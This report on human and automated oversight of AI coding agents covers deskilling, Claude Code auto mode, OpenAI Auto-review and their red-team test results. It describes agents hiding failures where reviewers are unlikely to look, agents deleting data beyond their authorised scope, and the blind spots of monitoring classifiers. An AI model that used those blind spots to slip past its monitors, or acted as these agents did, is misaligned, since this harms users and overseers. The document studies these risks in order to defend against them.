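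*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Detection before AI | Detection without AI, later |
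|---|---|---|
| **Poland**, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4%, while they still used AI on other days |
| **Norway**, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2%, after the AI was gone |
| **Norway**, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3%, after the AI was gone |

None of the Norwegian before-and-after changes was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI between the examinations that the study counted. Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The Norwegian study is also too small to settle the matter. For the experienced group, its unadjusted interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

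Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may naturally have improved over that time. Together, the results make a short-term drop in skill plausible among regular users and a permanent loss doubtful. An engineer who works with an agent every day is more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones. However, all of these studies measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes.

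### Does overseeing agents erode the ability to oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper reports no experiment of its own, and some steps of its argument are much better supported than others.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| People who delegate work to AI get less practice in judging that work. | Research on other tasks, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. No long-term measurements of people who review agents. |
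| People who mostly watch a system lose track of what it is doing. | Decades of research on automation, and interviews in which developers described feeling distant from the code they had to review. |
| Developers train agents partly on users' approvals, so careless approvals teach agents to produce requests that are easy to approve. | Evidence that users prefer agreeable models. The full loop is a prediction. |
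| Agents may learn which failures a reviewer is likely to miss, and hide them there. | Tests in which agents concealed failures. Learning a reviewer's blind spots is a conjecture. |

The feedback loop in the third row is the most worrying because it would make an agent's requests more persuasive as well as making the reviewer worse. This could happen without any developer intending it. If the company that trains the shop's agent counts each approval as a success, a short, confident request that hides the order histories counts as much as an honest one, and may be approved more often. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking approvals against a separate measure of whether the reviewer examined the action.

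The problem in the second row can develop within an afternoon. The engineer might still be an excellent programmer but have no idea why the agent is now working on the customer table. A better summary would help her then, whereas a skill that has faded over months needs practice without the agent.

### Mitchell and colleagues' proposals

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build interfaces that make reviewers think, and employers to organise work so that reviewers keep the ability to do so. Their interface proposals include forcing functions like those in the meals experiment, and questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. The engineer could then see the code edit and the database change side by side and judge whether they fit. This is safe only if the agent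 prepares the deletion without carrying it out.

For employers, they propose regular breaks, shifts for long or high-stakes tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI. They also propose that people regularly do the underlying task unaided, so that someone in the organisation still understands it. If each of the shop's four engineers worked without the agent for four hours a week, on tasks that would have taken two hours with it, the lost time would cost about $48,000 over 50 working weeks at $2 a minute. That is close to the $50,000 loss from one bad deletion, so the practice would have to prevent nearly one such accident a year to pay for itself through accident prevention alone, though engineers who understand the database are useful for other reasons.

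Some of the proposals conflict. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from the approval. The shop's engineer wants the receipts fixed, so a colleague from another team would be less tempted to hurry. But that colleague probably knows less about the customer records, and the same proposals call for reviewers with the expertise to judge the work. Rotation can also reduce expertise if it moves reviewers away just as they learn where an agent tends to go wrong. Monitoring reviewers for signs of fatigue is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could turn the data into a performance target.

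There is little evidence on how such changes work over months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports on a three-month study of eight tutors overseeing a conversational AI used by students, but the tutors had the redesigned interface for only about three weeks. According to the paper, the number of reviews required each week, which no interface can change, would probably also affect how tolerable the work was. The paper also reports that closer oversight had a drawback for the students, because tutors read more of what each of them wrote.

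### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the view that the effects on thinking are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise during a long process. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to review agents. The Norwegian results give some support to the view that people will adapt, at least as evidence that any loss need not be lasting.

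Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better tools to solve the problem. Several of their own proposals are tools, but they say that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or give a reviewer knowledge she lacks. This seems right, although there is better evidence for tools than for their organisational proposals. Researchers have shown with agents that clearer facts can help people refuse harmful requests, but nobody seems to have shown the same for rotation or unaided practice.

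The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers succeed in making agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. They also doubt that training on users' preferences can replace oversight, because users like fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical.

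A weaker version of this objection, that agents could improve faster than their reviewers decline, is harder to answer. If an agent attempted a tenth as many harmful actions while the reviewer's catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, the number of harmful actions that took effect would still fall by 89%, because the reviewer was stopping few of them to begin with. If the catch rate instead fell from 90% to 50%, the same improvement in the agent would only halve that number. The irony of automation therefore matters most to organisations with good reviewers, and to those that give agents more dangerous work as they improve.

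## Should software replace the human at the checkpoint?

Software doesn't get tired or lose practice, so some companies now let it answer permission prompts in place of a person. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, it stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the people did. But it lets some harmful actions through, and it works much better when somebody has clearly stated what the agent may do.

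### How auto mode works

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic introduced the mode as a research preview in 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August that year, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, it announced that the mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

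Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a permission prompt. It ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. The classifier checks nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests.

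The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this prevents the agent from influencing the classifier's decision with its explanations, and keeps instructions planted in files or web pages from reaching the classifier.

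The classifier blocks many actions by default, including releasing to production, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and merging code that no human has approved. A user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's shared history, but an explicit instruction to overwrite it does. Users can't lift the hard denies, such as the ban on sending sensitive data outside, and companies can add their own.

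At the online shop, the classifier would receive the engineer's request to fix the missing receipts and then the command to delete customer records. It would probably block the command, because she never mentioned a deletion. But it doesn't receive the results of the agent's database queries, so it would have no information about the 6,200 orders that belonged to those records. The classifier mostly checks whether the user authorised an action, not whether the action is wise, so if she had asked the agent to delete the duplicate customer records, the same command might well have gone through and destroyed the same orders.

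When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run, nobody is there to approve actions, so the agent continues without the blocked one.

The launch version decided in two stages. A quick check erred towards blocking, and a slower one rechecked whatever the first had flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

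| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick check alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both checks** | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic therefore accepted more missed harm in return for fewer wrong blocks. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. The company wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

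### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and has to ask before it does anything outside it. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent answers those requests instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **What it reviews** | Most shell commands and network requests, and file changes outside the project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits |
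| **What it receives** | The user's messages, project instructions and tool calls | The user's messages, tool calls and their results, and the agent's visible updates |
| **After repeated blocks** | Permission prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Auto-review can also run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. In the shop's case, such a check could count the orders that belonged to the duplicate records. Giving a reviewer more information is risky because some of it may come from an attacker.

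*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses the system internally. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the other seven and stopped to ask a person about three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720.

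The reviewer's 99% approval rate, like the 97% rate among Claude Code's users, doesn't show whether it catches harmful actions. Trębacz and colleagues tested that separately with invented cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of those in which the agent went too far without an attacker involved. They warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and that it isn't designed to catch an agent that hides its intentions, partly because it never reviews what happens inside the sandbox.

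### The commands that people approved

In Anthropic's experiment, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
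|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person's refusal or a software block had been enough to stop a command, people and software together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The software alone stopped 89.0%, so the people added about 0.6 percentage points. The software would have added 76 points to the share that the people stopped alone.

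The testers were also less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed, which were apparently harder for people too. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it wrongly allowed, or six of 116. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Auto mode would probably block a smaller share of harmful actions in everyday work, because the commands in this experiment were clearly dangerous and many harmful actions aren't. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% could depend heavily on which ones they were. The experiment doesn't show how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked, although the launch figure of 0.4% suggests that it wasn't blocking everything. Auto mode's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer, and this advantage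 over people is unlikely to depend on the choice of commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in the flagged real sessions described earlier. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were doing. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, the riskiest work ends up in the manual group, and manual review would look worse even if both kinds of review worked equally well. But auto mode sessions may also be longer, giving the agent more chances to do harm. If so, the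 comparison understates auto mode's advantage.

The selection of flagged sessions adds another problem. Suppose the safety systems flag every session with serious harm, along with some harmless ones. Then

share of all sessions with harm = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

If the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both groups, because 2.4% × 2.6 is about 6.3%. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, though it supports the same conclusion.

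### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested the classifier, partly on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

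Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic studied. But these attacks were designed to find failures, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the method without giving any rates. One of its general lessons is that developers of such reviewers still have to work out what it means for a user to authorise an action, particularly in tasks that last hours or days.

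Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because on average only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without it. A reviewer's effect is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more vulnerable. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

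In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that automated reviewers which judge only the text of a request and command can miss harm in the code that the command runs. The researchers got better results by running each command in an isolated copy and letting the reviewer judge its effects before making them permanent.

### Do an agent and its reviewer make the same mistakes?

An agent and a reviewer built on similar models may misunderstand the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In Claude Code, the agent and the default classifier are both Claude models.

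How much a second reviewer helps depends on this overlap. If two reviewers miss shares *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> of the harmful actions, the share that both miss normally lies within the limits set out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026):

*e*<sub>1</sub> × *e*<sub>2</sub> ≤ share missed by both ≤ the smaller of *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>

Two automated reviewers that each miss 11% would together miss between 1.2%, if their errors are unrelated, and 11%, if their errors overlap completely. The share can fall below 1.2% only if each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses. A company that adds a second classifier should therefore probably choose one from a different developer.

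Models can also be lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. The models were stricter when judging the same action in a fresh conversation. This supports using a separate reviewer, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do, instead of asking the agent to check itself.

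A separate software reviewer can still share the agent's gaps in knowledge. But people make some of the same errors as the software, as the testers' results show, and a person who relies on the agent's account of a command can easily adopt its mistake. Human reviewers are most likely to help when they know facts that no model has been given, such as which customer records hold the order histories.

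### Who controls the reviewer?

A company that uses auto mode depends on one supplier, Anthropic, for the agent, the reviewer and most of the default rules. Anthropic also ran or commissioned most of the tests, can switch auto mode off from its own servers, and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

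Customers can turn auto mode off, require a permission prompt for particular actions, or choose a different Claude model as the classifier. OpenAI has published Auto-review's code and default policy, so outsiders can inspect both. A company that relies on manual approval also depends on its supplier, because the supplier designs the screen the reviewer sees.

Software is also much easier to test than people are. The shop could test a classifier on a thousand planted commands in an afternoon, whereas human reviewers would get tired and might come to expect tests. The shop would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model or the rules, but it could measure the catch rate on its own systems instead of relying on Anthropic's figure.

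### Who is responsible when no one approved the action?

Unlike an employee, a classifier can't explain a decision to a customer, be dismissed or be held liable for damage. If it allows the deletion, nobody at the shop has approved it, and according to the supplier's documentation, auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. For high-risk systems, EU law will require people who can oversee the system and intervene, so software can assist them but not replace them.

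The company could avoid the moral crumple zone that Elish described by holding someone responsible for choosing auto mode, setting its rules and checking its results, because that person has time to think and the authority to change things. This works only if the company names that person beforehand. Otherwise the engineer can say that the software approved the command, her manager can say that it was the supplier's default, and nobody is held responsible for the lost orders.

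### Limiting access instead

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepted in August that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

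The shop's figures support him where access isn't essential. The deletion had an expected loss of $500. A human reviewer who catches 17% of harmful requests would reduce that to $415, and an automated reviewer that misses 11% would reduce it to $55. Removing the agent's permission to delete records would reduce it to zero, unless the agent found another way to delete them or persuaded the engineer to do it.

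If one action in a thousand is harmful and auto mode misses 11% of harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% over a thousand actions and 67% over ten thousand. Auto mode encourages users to give agents longer tasks, so a low miss rate doesn't necessarily mean few accidents. Still, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many harmful actions in auto mode as under the testers' manual approval before more of them got through.

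Tight limits have the drawbacks described earlier, and Anthropic points out that sandboxes also take a lot of work to maintain, since someone has to configure each new ability. The shop could still combine Willison's approach with automated review by removing every permission the agent doesn't need and letting software review how it uses the rest.

### What remains for people to do

With an automated reviewer, people still have to decide what the agent can access, write the rules, judge the cases that the software refers to them, and withdraw the agent if it proves unsafe.

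Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that the rules matter more than the choice of classifier. They tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, such as deleting another person's files. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of the agent's tool calls, so the reviewers could hardly have applied it.

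Yang and colleagues then added a short statement of the permitted scope to each request. Miss rates on the 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Stronger models didn't consistently help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statements, they attempted no actions outside the scope in 384 runs. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers took the statements from the benchmark's answer key. The shop's engineer would have to think of the right rule herself. In an earlier experiment, people who wrote their own standing rules blocked less overreach than people who approved each action.

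Some of Anthropic's customers keep some decisions for themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before it sends them. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. These accounts come from satisfied customers and don't show how well the arrangements work, but the choices are sensible for actions that nobody can undo.

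The cases that reach a person may also be easier to take seriously. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the classifier at its launch rates would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 harmful ones. About one in six blocked actions would then be harmful, compared with one in a thousand of all actions. People notice problems more readily when problems are common. But five in six blocks would still be false alarms, which could teach the engineer to override the classifier without looking. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well people judge these cases.

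This division of work can amount to human-in-command in the 2019 sense, but only if someone has decided whether and how to use the system. A company has made no such decision if its sessions switched to auto mode because its supplier changed the default and no one at the company considered the change. Its managers could still withdraw the agent, but they would first need to know that something was wrong. Claude Code lists the actions that the classifier blocked, but not the harmful ones it mistakenly allowed. To find those, someone at the company would have to compare a sample of the agent's actions with what the company had meant to permit.
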